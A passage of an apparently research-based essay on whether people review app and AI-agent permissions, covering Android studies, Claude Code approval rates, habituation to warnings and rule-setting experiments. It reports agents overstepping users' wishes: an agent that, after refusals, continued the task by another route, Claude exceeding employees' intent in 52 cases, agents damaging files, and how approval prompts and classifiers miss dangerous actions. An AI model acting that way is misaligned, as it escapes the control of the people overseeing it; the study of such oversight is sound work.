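Even so, many of the revocations must have been real. People said they hadn't needed the feature for about half of the 682, and they mentioned privacy for 31%. Prange and colleagues also noticed that people often revoked permissions that didn't affect how they used an app. For instance, someone who only watches TikTok videos can revoke its camera access and keep watching. The Google users seem to have reasoned similarly when they wanted to remove apps they no longer used.

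### Counting what people do in Settings

Two earlier studies give a better idea of how often people deliberately withdraw a permission, because they recorded people's on-screen choices. Both could distinguish answers to runtime prompts from changes made in Android's Settings menu, which people have to open themselves.

*Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. Participants were told that the study was about how people interact with apps, and privacy wasn't mentioned until the exit survey, so they had less reason to be more careful than usual. They made 95% of their permission decisions at a prompt and 5% in Settings, where 29% of the decisions were denials.

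If those shares hold for all 2,676 decisions in the log, people denied permissions in Settings about 40 times over the six weeks, or once for every four people. Even this may overstate how often people withdrew a grant, since some of those denials could be for permissions they had never granted.

*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) found more activity. It recorded 36,152 permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, each of whom took part for 30 days between November 2019 and May 2020. About 8% of the decisions were made in Settings, and 40% of those withdrew a permission granted earlier. Those withdrawals made up about 3% of all decisions. There were roughly 1,150 of them, or two for every three people over the 30 days.

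That 3% is a share of the month's decisions, not of the permissions in force, so it isn't a revocation rate in the sense used here. The revocation rate must have been smaller still. If each phone held 100 permissions, two withdrawals for every three people would be a rate of about 0.7% a month. A few people who withdrew many permissions at once could also account for a large part of that average.

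Over the same length of time, the 2022 log from Prange and colleagues implies about 29 revocations per person, more than 40 times as many as Cao and colleagues recorded. Part of the gap arises because Cao and colleagues counted related permissions as one, while Prange and colleagues counted them separately. But even if every four revocations in the 2022 log were one decision, the rate would still be about ten times higher. The two groups of people may also have differed. The most likely reason for most of the gap is that Cao and colleagues counted people's choices, while Prange and colleagues counted any permission that went from on to off.

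When people did go to Settings, they more often turned a permission on than off. Grants made up about 60% of the decisions there in the study by Cao and colleagues and 71% in the one by Bonné and colleagues. When people denied a request at a prompt, they often said they could always grant the permission later. They gave this reason for 27% of denials in Cao and colleagues' study and 40% in Bonné and colleagues'. People are likely to notice a mistaken refusal because part of the app stops working, whereas a mistaken grant usually has no such visible effect.

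People rarely withdraw permissions, and this matters more because their first answers don't always keep matching what they want. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) found a mismatch in about one request in seven.

### Deleting the app instead

Deleting an app is a simpler way to end its phone permissions. The participants followed by Bonné and colleagues removed an average of 12 apps each in six weeks. When the researchers asked about 775 of the removals, people said they no longer used the app in 40% of cases and mentioned uncomfortable permissions in only 4%. People therefore ended many permissions without reviewing them, and a study that only counts changes in Settings will miss these removals.

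Connected accounts don't remove permissions automatically in the same way. Several people in the Google survey had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised to find that it still had access to their account. One wrote, "I was unaware these permissions were still on the app."

People may treat access to their fitness data similarly. Prange and colleagues summarise a study by Zufferey and colleagues, which found that people rarely withdrew other companies' access to this data after granting it. Some had forgotten about the permission, and others didn't know they could withdraw it.

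AI agents fall somewhere between phones and online accounts. When a developer deletes the folder of a finished project, she also deletes the Claude Code rules saved in it. Codex saves its approved commands in her home directory, so those rules remain after she deletes the folder. She doesn't have to look at the rules in either case.

### Comparing the measures

These studies measured quite different things, so their results are easy to confuse. The table converts the three phone logs to a common 30-day period.

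| Study | Kind of measure | What people said or did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balash and colleagues | Self-reported frequency | Review connected apps rarely or never | 80% |
| Balash and colleagues | Self-reported frequency | Review sign-in links rarely or never | 78% |
| Prange and colleagues | Self-reported frequency | Look at the Permission Manager at least monthly | 18% |
| Balash and colleagues | Stated preference | Want to remove at least one app they were shown | 43% |
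| Balash and colleagues | Intention | Expect to review their apps in six months | 71% |
| Balash and colleagues | Attitude | Want reminders at least yearly | 95% |
| Bonné and colleagues | Observed change | Denied a permission in Settings | About 0.2 per person |
| Cao and colleagues | Observed change | Withdrew a grant in Settings | About 0.7 per person |
| Prange and colleagues | Observed change | Had a permission go from on to off, for any reason | About 29 per person |

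The self-reported frequencies are the only figures here on how often people look at their permissions, and they rely on the memory of people who often couldn't remember granting those permissions. The logs are better evidence, but they only show how often people change permissions.

The 95% and 71% figures measure attitudes and plans, so they are good evidence that people like the idea of reviewing their apps but no evidence that they do it. The same is true of the 92% of participants in the study by Prange and colleagues who wanted an alert when an app asked to use the camera.

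Google could answer much of this question because it runs the page that lists connected apps. It could count how many account holders open that page in a year and how many of them remove anything while there.

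## Does approving actions one by one make up for not reviewing the rules?

Approving actions one by one only partly makes up for not reviewing the rules. A developer who never opens her settings might still feel in control because the agent asks before many of its actions, and if she reads those requests carefully, it may matter less that she has forgotten her rules. But the agent doesn't ask about actions that a saved rule already allows, and people seem to miss most of the dangerous requests they do see.

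The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Surveys, a small experiment and older research on security warnings mostly support that evidence, but none of them includes observations of developers answering real approval prompts in their own projects.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company took this as a sign that many users were approving prompts by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

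The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because when dangerous requests are rare, missing all of them barely changes it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are unhelpful and one is dangerous. A developer who reads everything and rejects all 31 approves 96.9%. A developer who rejects the 30 unhelpful requests but misses the dangerous one approves 97.0%.

As the approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, the rejection rate more than halved in five months. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have made fewer requests worth rejecting. Auto mode also became available in that time, so the kind of people still answering prompts in August may have differed from those in March. The spread of allow rules should, if anything, have lowered the approval rate, since a saved rule removes requests its owner would always have approved. Anthropic doesn't explain how it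 calculated either figure, so the two may not be comparable.

### One dangerous command per session

To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

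Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic doesn't publish the figures of 137 and 110, but they follow from its other counts. These testers would probably have added very little to the classifier. If each command had needed approval from both, the number caught would have risen from 937 to 943. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

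Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' attention may have worn out, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. People who approve everything without reading it get through prompts faster, so the group that reached 50 may have contained more of them from the start.

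Anthropic could have dealt with much of this by randomizing when the dangerous command appeared, but it doesn't say whether it did. The 5% figure probably also comes from a fairly small group, since the overall figure, 13.6%, is much closer to 17%.

### Would developers do better on their own machines?

People might be more careful in real work than the testers were, because the testers had little to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

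Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, and it calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them. If they resembled the commands the classifier was designed to block, the 89% would overstate how well it works. In March, the classifier did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17%, or about nine.

Some of those 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch dangerous requests in real work. The collection can't show how many they miss, because it wouldn't include actions that nobody noticed.

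A reviewer could catch every dangerous command by rejecting everything, so false alarms matter too. In the March test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code inside Anthropic. There is no matching figure for the testers.

None of these doubts seems large enough to reverse the result. Even if developers working on their own projects spotted such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them.

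Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work, such as work on a live database. Anthropic doesn't say whether users approved the harmful actions at a prompt or allow rules let them through. If rules let many of them through, the 6.3% partly measures the effect of unreviewed permissions.

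Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. In March it wrote that moving to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people look more carefully at dialogs other than permission requests. They may well do so, but people also often reject plans for different reasons than they reject commands. A plan is a draft, and a developer can turn one down because she prefers another library or wants the work done in a different order. She also loses little by rejecting it, because the work hasn't started.

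People may ask for plans mostly when a task is difficult, which would give them more to object to. Plans also appear much less often than commands and contain more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information. To test whether the format itself makes people more careful, a study would have to randomly assign users to see the same risky step either in a plan or as a command.

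Someone who reads an approval prompt carefully may still not know what the action will do. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example in its analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31 of the reports, the user had approved an action from a prompt that didn't make its effects clear. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. Since the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how often prompts fail.

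### Would a better screen help?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the information on the screen matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. The user can't see the problem without knowing what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

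Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests using one of four screens. Six of the requests were harmless and six broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
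| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With the plainest screen, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though they spent about 16 seconds on a typical decision. Inattention can't have been the whole problem; the screen also lacked information they needed.

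Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around consequences may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. Hossain and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for other factors, the fourth screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The plausible range ran from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the reorganisation might have had no effect. Only 20 people used each screen. When the violation depended on several steps in sequence, people using either screen approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

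These rates wouldn't carry over to ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and a developer performed like the people who used the fourth screen, she would reject about 140 harmless requests and have a three-in-four chance of catching the unsafe one. She would probably become more lenient within a day. At the median speeds in the study, reviewing 100 requests would also take 27 minutes with the plainest screen and 55 minutes with the fourth. A screen like the fourth might suit a few important decisions, but developers are unlikely to spend an hour a day approving test runs.

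### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

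These answers probably overstate how careful people are, as in the Google survey. Elsewhere in the practitioner survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully. The participants were also volunteers from the researchers' contacts and from online communities, who may care more about permissions than most people.

People in the interviews had different reasons for paying less attention. One still read each request and decided by hand, but called this "exhausting", which is how consent fatigue begins. Another got used to the requests: "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring." A third often approved requests without much thought because of deadlines. Better screens might help the second person, but they wouldn't give the third more time.

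About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, their attention goes roughly where it should. The 1,053 testers are a reason to doubt this, since a clearly dangerous command should have stood out to them.

Similarly, 64% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%). Some of this is sensible, because a familiar, low-risk action doesn't need close review every time.

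Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because some actions leave no trace in it. For example, an agent can read a password file and send the contents elsewhere, and the finished program can still look perfect.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve. The survey can't show which came first, since a developer may have learned about the risk from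 a bad experience after approving something carelessly.

### How habituation builds up

Habituation can develop even when people see only a few warnings a day. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 102 university students for three working weeks as they installed and rated Android apps from a website. Before each installation, the site listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They had also tested the students on the list, so the students knew which apps to refuse.

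The students saw fewer than five warnings a day. Overall, the share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% at the start to 64% after three weeks. It fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those for whom the site kept changing the warning's appearance.

Each warning made the students only slightly less likely to refuse a risky app, but the effect added up. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of refusing started at about 8 to 1 and fell by about 2.7% with each further warning. After about 71 warnings, the number each student saw over the three weeks, the odds were down to about 1.2 to 1, or a 54% chance of refusing. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day would pass 71 on her second day.

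A break partly restored people's attention. The odds of refusing a risky app were about twice as high when the warning came after at least a day without one, though this estimate was imprecise. Vance and colleagues found a similar pattern in a laboratory study in which 15 people viewed images of warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Each time a warning reappeared, their eyes settled on fewer points and their brains responded less. Both measures partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days. The average number of points people looked at in each image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

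Habituation may not fully explain the students' behaviour. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so students could reasonably have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But those who saw the changing design also came to no harm, and they kept refusing more often, which suggests that the sameness of the warnings was at least partly responsible.

Agent prompts could be worse, because a harmless request, such as running the tests, usually looks the same as a dangerous one, such as deleting a folder. Experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell them apart. Making the warnings look different or require a different response reduced the effect. An agent could do this only if a classifier or the user's own rules first identified which requests are serious.

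### What approval can't replace

Runtime approval has an advantage over a review of the settings because the user knows what she is trying to do at that moment. A developer who has asked for a change to a web page can see that a request to read her email doesn't fit the task. She might find it much harder to judge a rule about email in a list of 72, months after she saved it. Salerno and colleagues also report that in Yan's experiment, rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action did.

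But she can't catch an action that never produces a prompt. A rule allowing Python, for example, lets the agent run new scripts without asking her. Auto mode partly addresses this by setting aside the broadest rules, but Anthropic says its list of these rules will inevitably be incomplete. Narrower rules still let actions run without the classifier checking them.

Refusing a request at a prompt doesn't change the rules either. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the user couldn't tell whether this was consistent with the refusals. The agent may have found a method it was allowed to use. To forbid an action permanently, the user has to write a rule against it.

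Prompts can also create more unreviewed rules, because a tired or hurried user may choose not to be asked again. Salerno and colleagues argue that products shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a sign of what someone wants, because they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

Reviewing the rules would make the prompts work better, because the rules determine how many prompts there are and what they are about. The developer could keep her rule for `npm test`, which saves her forty interruptions a week, and delete the one for Python. The agent would then ask about every Python script, including the harmless one that reformats dates, which would take up some of her attention. She could avoid most of these extra prompts by allowing only the date script, although the agent might later edit that script to do something else.

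## Does a permission set once still fit later?

A permission set once often doesn't fit later, so many people would probably find something to change if they reviewed theirs. In a phone study lasting about a month, people's first answer about an app's access to a type of data matched their later answers about 85% of the time. Among people whose answers varied, it matched only about 64% of the time. None of the agent studies so far has followed saved rules for that long.

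The developer's permanent rule for `npm test` could stop fitting if her situation, her wishes or the rule's scope changes. She may be happy for the agent to run the tests on an ordinary afternoon, but not while she is showing a customer the database the tests write to. After the agent breaks something, she may want to watch every command for a while. The rule's scope can widen because `npm test` runs whatever script is currently set in the project's configuration. If a colleague adds a step that uploads the test results, her old rule covers the upload too.

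Reviewing permissions lets a user end one they no longer want, but it helps much less when they want a permission on some days and not on others.

### The same app at a different moment

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged apps' requests for protected data and sometimes took a screenshot when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, the researchers showed people screenshots from their own phones, told them what the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have blocked that access.

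Of the 36 people, 30 would have blocked at least one request. They would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests they judged from screenshots (35%). They objected to 29% of requests from apps open on the screen and 43% of requests from apps running in the background. For example, one screenshot showed a game of Solitaire while Spotify, in the background, was scanning for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location.

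About three quarters of the requests in the logs came when people had no sign that the app was running. So when people grant a permission while using an app, the app will mostly use that permission in situations different from the one they had in mind.

The 35% would probably be lower for permissions people had chosen one by one. At the time, Android users had to accept all of an app's permissions or none, so they may never have wanted to grant many of these. In 79 of the 149 cases, people objected because they guessed that the app didn't need the data, and Wijesekera and colleagues acknowledge that people might have allowed more if they had understood the reason for the request.

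### Does the first answer predict later ones?

The same research group tested saved answers more directly in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. They followed 131 people for an average of 32 days in early 2016. About once a day, participants answered a phone prompt about whether they would have allowed a request an app had just made. The researchers treated each person's first answer for an app and permission as a saved rule, as Android had recently begun to do, and checked it against later answers about the same pair.

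| Group | Share of people | First answer matched later answers (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Denied between 10% and 90% of requests | 47% | 64.5% |
| Denied almost everything or almost nothing | 53% | 93.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 84.6% |

The overall figure hides a large difference between people. Saved answers worked well for those who nearly always gave the same answer, which is true almost by definition. For the other 47%, the first answer may have predicted later ones little better than chance. Someone who denied 70% of requests at random would match her own first answer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If she denied 80%, she would match it 68% of the time.

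For the median person, the saved answer allowed something unwanted in 6.6% of cases and blocked something wanted in 5.0%. A careful review would therefore have led people to loosen some permissions and tighten others.

The researchers tested a version that asked again when an app moved between the foreground and the background. It needed about 16 prompts per person over the study instead of 12, but matched people's later answers no better. Asking every time wasn't feasible because apps made a sensitive request about once every six seconds.

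People's answers in this study had no effect on their phones. They refused 60% of the requests, which is surely more than they would have refused if doing so had stopped their apps from working. On the other hand, the researchers consider the 84.6% figure an upper limit for real phones, citing earlier work that found 79% of first requests for a permission didn't reveal any sensitive data. On a real phone, users would often give their permanent answer before the app had done the thing they might object to.

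Reviewing a permission does little to fix this kind of mismatch if the only choices are on and off. Suppose someone wants an app to know her location while she is navigating, but not overnight. Neither choice suits her, however often she checks the settings. She needs a narrower permission that applies only while the app is open.

Permission rules for agents have the same weakness, because a command can look the same whether the agent is cleaning up a test project or working on a live system.

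### When a grant widens by itself

Android groups related permissions so that people see fewer prompts. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) explains how this lets an old grant expand to cover new permissions. Suppose a user allows a login app to read her text messages so that it can pick up one-time codes. A later update adds a request to send text messages. Reading and sending belong to the same group, so Android grants the new permission without asking her. A criminal who took over the app could then send premium-rate messages at her expense.

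Researchers tested nine permission groups on phones running Android 16. For each group, they installed a test app, granted it one permission, and then installed an update that requested another from the same group. Android granted the extra permission every time, with no prompt or notification.

They also compared successive versions of about 2.2 million apps released between 2013 and 2025. About 381,000 of them (17%) had added permissions within a group they already used, with an average of 2.4 new permissions each. These were mostly ordinary apps, and only 1.6% had been flagged as malicious by at least 20 antivirus programs.

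The 17% is a share of apps, not of the permissions on people's phones. It is based on what developers requested, and an app gains nothing this way from a user who refused the original permission. For about 23% of the apps that expanded, the compared versions came from different app stores, so perhaps nobody updated from one to the other.

The practice may also have become less common. Akanji and colleagues report that the number of apps expanding in a year peaked at around 22,000 in 2016 and was between about 500 and 2,700 from 2022 to 2024. Those yearly counts must leave out many apps, though, because even thirteen years at the peak would total only 286,000.

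The best evidence of what a user might experience comes from one phone with 214 apps, which the researchers monitored for 96 days using their own app. They recorded 23 of these silent additions, spread over 13 apps. Such additions still happen, though one phone can't show what is typical.

Someone who reviewed her phone's settings could easily miss that an update had given an app more access. Android's settings page has one switch for a whole group of permissions, and the switch looks the same before and after the update. If she had let an app see her photos and an update added her videos, she could only keep or withdraw access to both.

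An agent's rules can come to allow more without any update to the agent. When a colleague changes the test script, the entry in the developer's list still reads `npm test`, so she would have to open the script to notice the change.

Rules written in everyday language can also fail because the system may misjudge which actions they cover. In Yan's program, a language model sorts an agent's tools into categories such as spending or deleting, so that one rule can cover many tools. In a simulation on 120 tools, a "never" rule for a category failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it.

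Yan also had the model sort ten hard-to-classify tools ten times each, and it gave five of them different action labels on different runs. A user's rule against deleting things could therefore cover a tool one day and not the next. Yan's program reduces this risk by saving each tool's labels, but they could still change whenever the tool has to be sorted again.

### When the user's wishes change

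There is weaker evidence on how people's wishes change over time. The Google users wanted to remove about a quarter of their connected apps, often ones they had stopped using. Review is best suited to unused apps, because users no longer need the permissions and lose almost nothing by withdrawing them. But nobody recorded what those users wanted when they first connected the apps, so some of the permissions may have been unwanted from the start.

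The month-long phone study can't settle this either. When someone allowed a request one week and refused a similar one the next, they may have changed their mind or been responding to a different situation. To tell which, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same situation months apart.

People can also change their answers within minutes. Before starting Yan's experiment, participants said what an AI assistant should do in eight situations. Later, a simulated assistant asked them for permission to do similar things. For 56 of these requests, the participant had answered "never" to the matching question, but participants approved 24 of the 56. Seventeen of the 35 people in this part of the experiment did this at least once.

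The people asked may not have changed their minds. The earlier questions included a reminder that the user hadn't requested the action. One, for example, described the assistant reading "your private messages, which you didn't ask it to touch". The later prompt left out this reminder, so people had to notice for themselves that the action wasn't part of the task.

### An experiment with rules for agents

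Yan's main question was whether people are better protected when they set rules in advance or when they decide as they go. In the experiment, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software each supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, including sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing some travel plans.

Eleven of the actions were necessary, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

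- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- posting publicly about the trip
- reading bank transactions
- reading private messages

One group approved or denied every action. In another group, a model had already allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, for the user to decide. People in the last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically for this group.

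| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Setting rules cut the number of prompts but didn't clearly save time overall.

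Only 10 of the 140 rules the 35 people set were "allow", so careless "allow" rules weren't the main reason. Of the rest, 114 were "ask" and 16 were "never". The next table shows what happened to all 245 overreach actions the group faced, seven per person.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
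| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, people had approved 133 at a prompt. If they had approved prompts at the same rate as the group that was asked about every action, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, close to that group's 59.6%. Almost all of the gap between the two groups therefore came from how people answered prompts after they had set their rules.

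Some difference in approval rates was likely, because a "never" rule removes requests that its owner would probably have refused, but that effect is too small to explain the result. Even if the rule-setters had been willing to approve 40.3% of all 245 overreach actions, like the first group, and every action they would have approved had come up under an "ask" rule, they would have approved only about 50% of their prompts, not 67%. People may have relaxed because they thought their rules were already protecting them, but Yan's experiment can't show whether they did.

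Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan defined overreach by the task, not by what people wanted, and someone might be glad to have the assistant call the airport. All 31 rule-setters who saw that request approved it. The gap is just as wide without that request, with rule-setters approving 61% of the remaining overreach prompts, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve each action.

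A review might have helped these people with their setting for private information. None of the necessary actions involved private information, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for it, and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests they saw. If those 23 had switched to "never", the group would have blocked 53% of overreach instead of 40%, without losing any necessary action. They could hardly have known this in advance, but they could have seen it in a record of the day. For the other three categories, "never" would also have stopped something the task required, so people would have needed narrower rules.

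Nobody had the chance to make such a change, because participants took about 11 minutes on average and never returned on a later day to look at their rules. The experiment is evidence about how well new rules work, but not about whether people maintain them or whether old rules go out of date.

The assignment to groups was also only partly random. Yan ran short of rule-setters and recruited more people directly into that group. These recruits made up 19 of the group's final 35 members, but the result doesn't seem to depend on them. Among the 94 people who were originally assigned at random, rule-setters blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved everything and 19.0 points less than those with automated review. A bigger limitation is that none of the money, messages or files were real.

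### Predicting answers from past choices

If people mostly choose "ask", software might prompt them less often by learning from their earlier answers. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* reports that a model could predict phone users' answers 96.8% of the time from the context of a request and the user's past decisions.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that surveyed 203 developers, tried something similar for agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. In each scenario, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a particular tool, such as a Social Security number with a tax service, and whether that decision would be permanent or apply only that time.

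The researchers gave a language model some of each person's permanent answers, along with facts such as their age and attitude to privacy. They also gave it predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The model then predicted the person's other permanent answers.

| What the model had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the person's past choices | 66.9% |
| Choices from 1–4 requests | 77.7% |
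| All the available choices | 85.1% |
| All the available choices, counting only its most confident quarter of predictions | 94.4% |

About 69% of the permanent answers were approvals, so a program that allowed everything would have scored about 69%. Without any past choices, the model did slightly worse than that. With all of them, it did about 16 points better, but it still predicted approval for about 15% of the requests that people had permanently refused.

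The test also left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues excluded every answer that applied to only one occasion, and on average those made up more than half of all answers. The model therefore predicted choices only where people had been willing to make a lasting choice, and Yan's participants were rarely willing to do that.

The study doesn't show whether old choices remain a good guide, either. People gave all their answers in one session of about 18 minutes, and the researchers used some answers to predict others. The 85.1% shows how consistent people were within that session, and a choice made months earlier could be a worse guide.

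One of the study's findings suggests that old choices could become less useful if an agent's behavior changes. When the assistant asked only for data it needed, 32% of people never gave a permanent refusal. When it also asked for unnecessary data, that share fell to 21%, even though people saw fewer of these scenarios and so had fewer chances to refuse. A model that learned someone's choices while an agent asked only for necessary data might be too permissive once the agent started asking for more.

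### Do past approvals show what people want?

Using past approvals to set future permissions assumes that people meant them. Salerno and colleagues object that people may approve out of fatigue or because of a deadline. A high accuracy score doesn't rule this out, since someone who clicks "Allow" on everything without reading would be perfectly predictable. The model built by Wu and colleagues tended to do better for people whose answers varied little between areas of life, who may have had settled preferences or may have stopped thinking about the questions.

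Fatigue probably didn't affect that study much, since it was short and warned people to watch for unnecessary requests. Even so, participants often agreed to share data that a task didn't require. They agreed about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the data was required, and about 38% of the time when they correctly believed it wasn't. A model trained on these answers would learn the participants' mistakes along with their preferences.

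Fatigue is a more serious problem in ordinary use, where people answer far more prompts. A system that learned from approvals would infer that Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, did not object to such commands. It would also count the 24 approvals in Yan's experiment as evidence that people wanted an assistant to do things they had just said it should never do.

Past approvals are still useful evidence despite this objection. If the developer has approved `npm test` forty times and never regretted it, she will probably accept it again. Those approvals are weaker evidence for a broader rule, such as one allowing every `npm` command. Yan suggests that an agent could notice a narrow pattern, such as repeated approvals of messages to one person, and propose a rule for the user to confirm. That seems sensible as long as the user doesn't confirm the rule as carelessly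 as she approved the messages. The agent could reduce that risk by waiting to propose rules until she isn't in the middle of a task.

Refusals are probably better evidence than approvals. Refusing a real request usually holds up the work, so a tired or hurried person has less reason to refuse without thinking. This doesn't apply when refusing disrupts nothing. In the month-long phone study, many of the people who nearly always gave the same answer refused almost everything, and nothing on their phones stopped working as a result.

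Researchers could test the objection by showing people a sample of their past approvals a week later and asking which they would give again. Wijesekera and colleagues did something similar in 2015 when they showed people screenshots of what their apps had been doing. A study of agents could compare a model's predictions with both the original clicks and these considered answers. If the predictions matched the clicks much better, the model would mostly be learning people's habits.

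## Why do people leave old permissions in place?

People probably leave old permissions in place mainly because nothing makes them decide again. The best evidence comes from subscriptions, which people drop far more often when they get a new payment card and have to decide whether to renew. Some AI agent products also offer no clear way to withdraw a permission.

Any of four explanations could account for an unchanged list of permissions. They lead to different predictions, so researchers can tell them apart.

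| Explanation | What researchers would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The setting is preset | People keep whichever option comes preset |
| A review seems to cost more than it is worth | People review more when it takes less time or more is at stake |
| The user has forgotten the grant | People who happen to see the list want to remove some of it |
| The controls are hard to find or missing | People try to withdraw a grant and fail |

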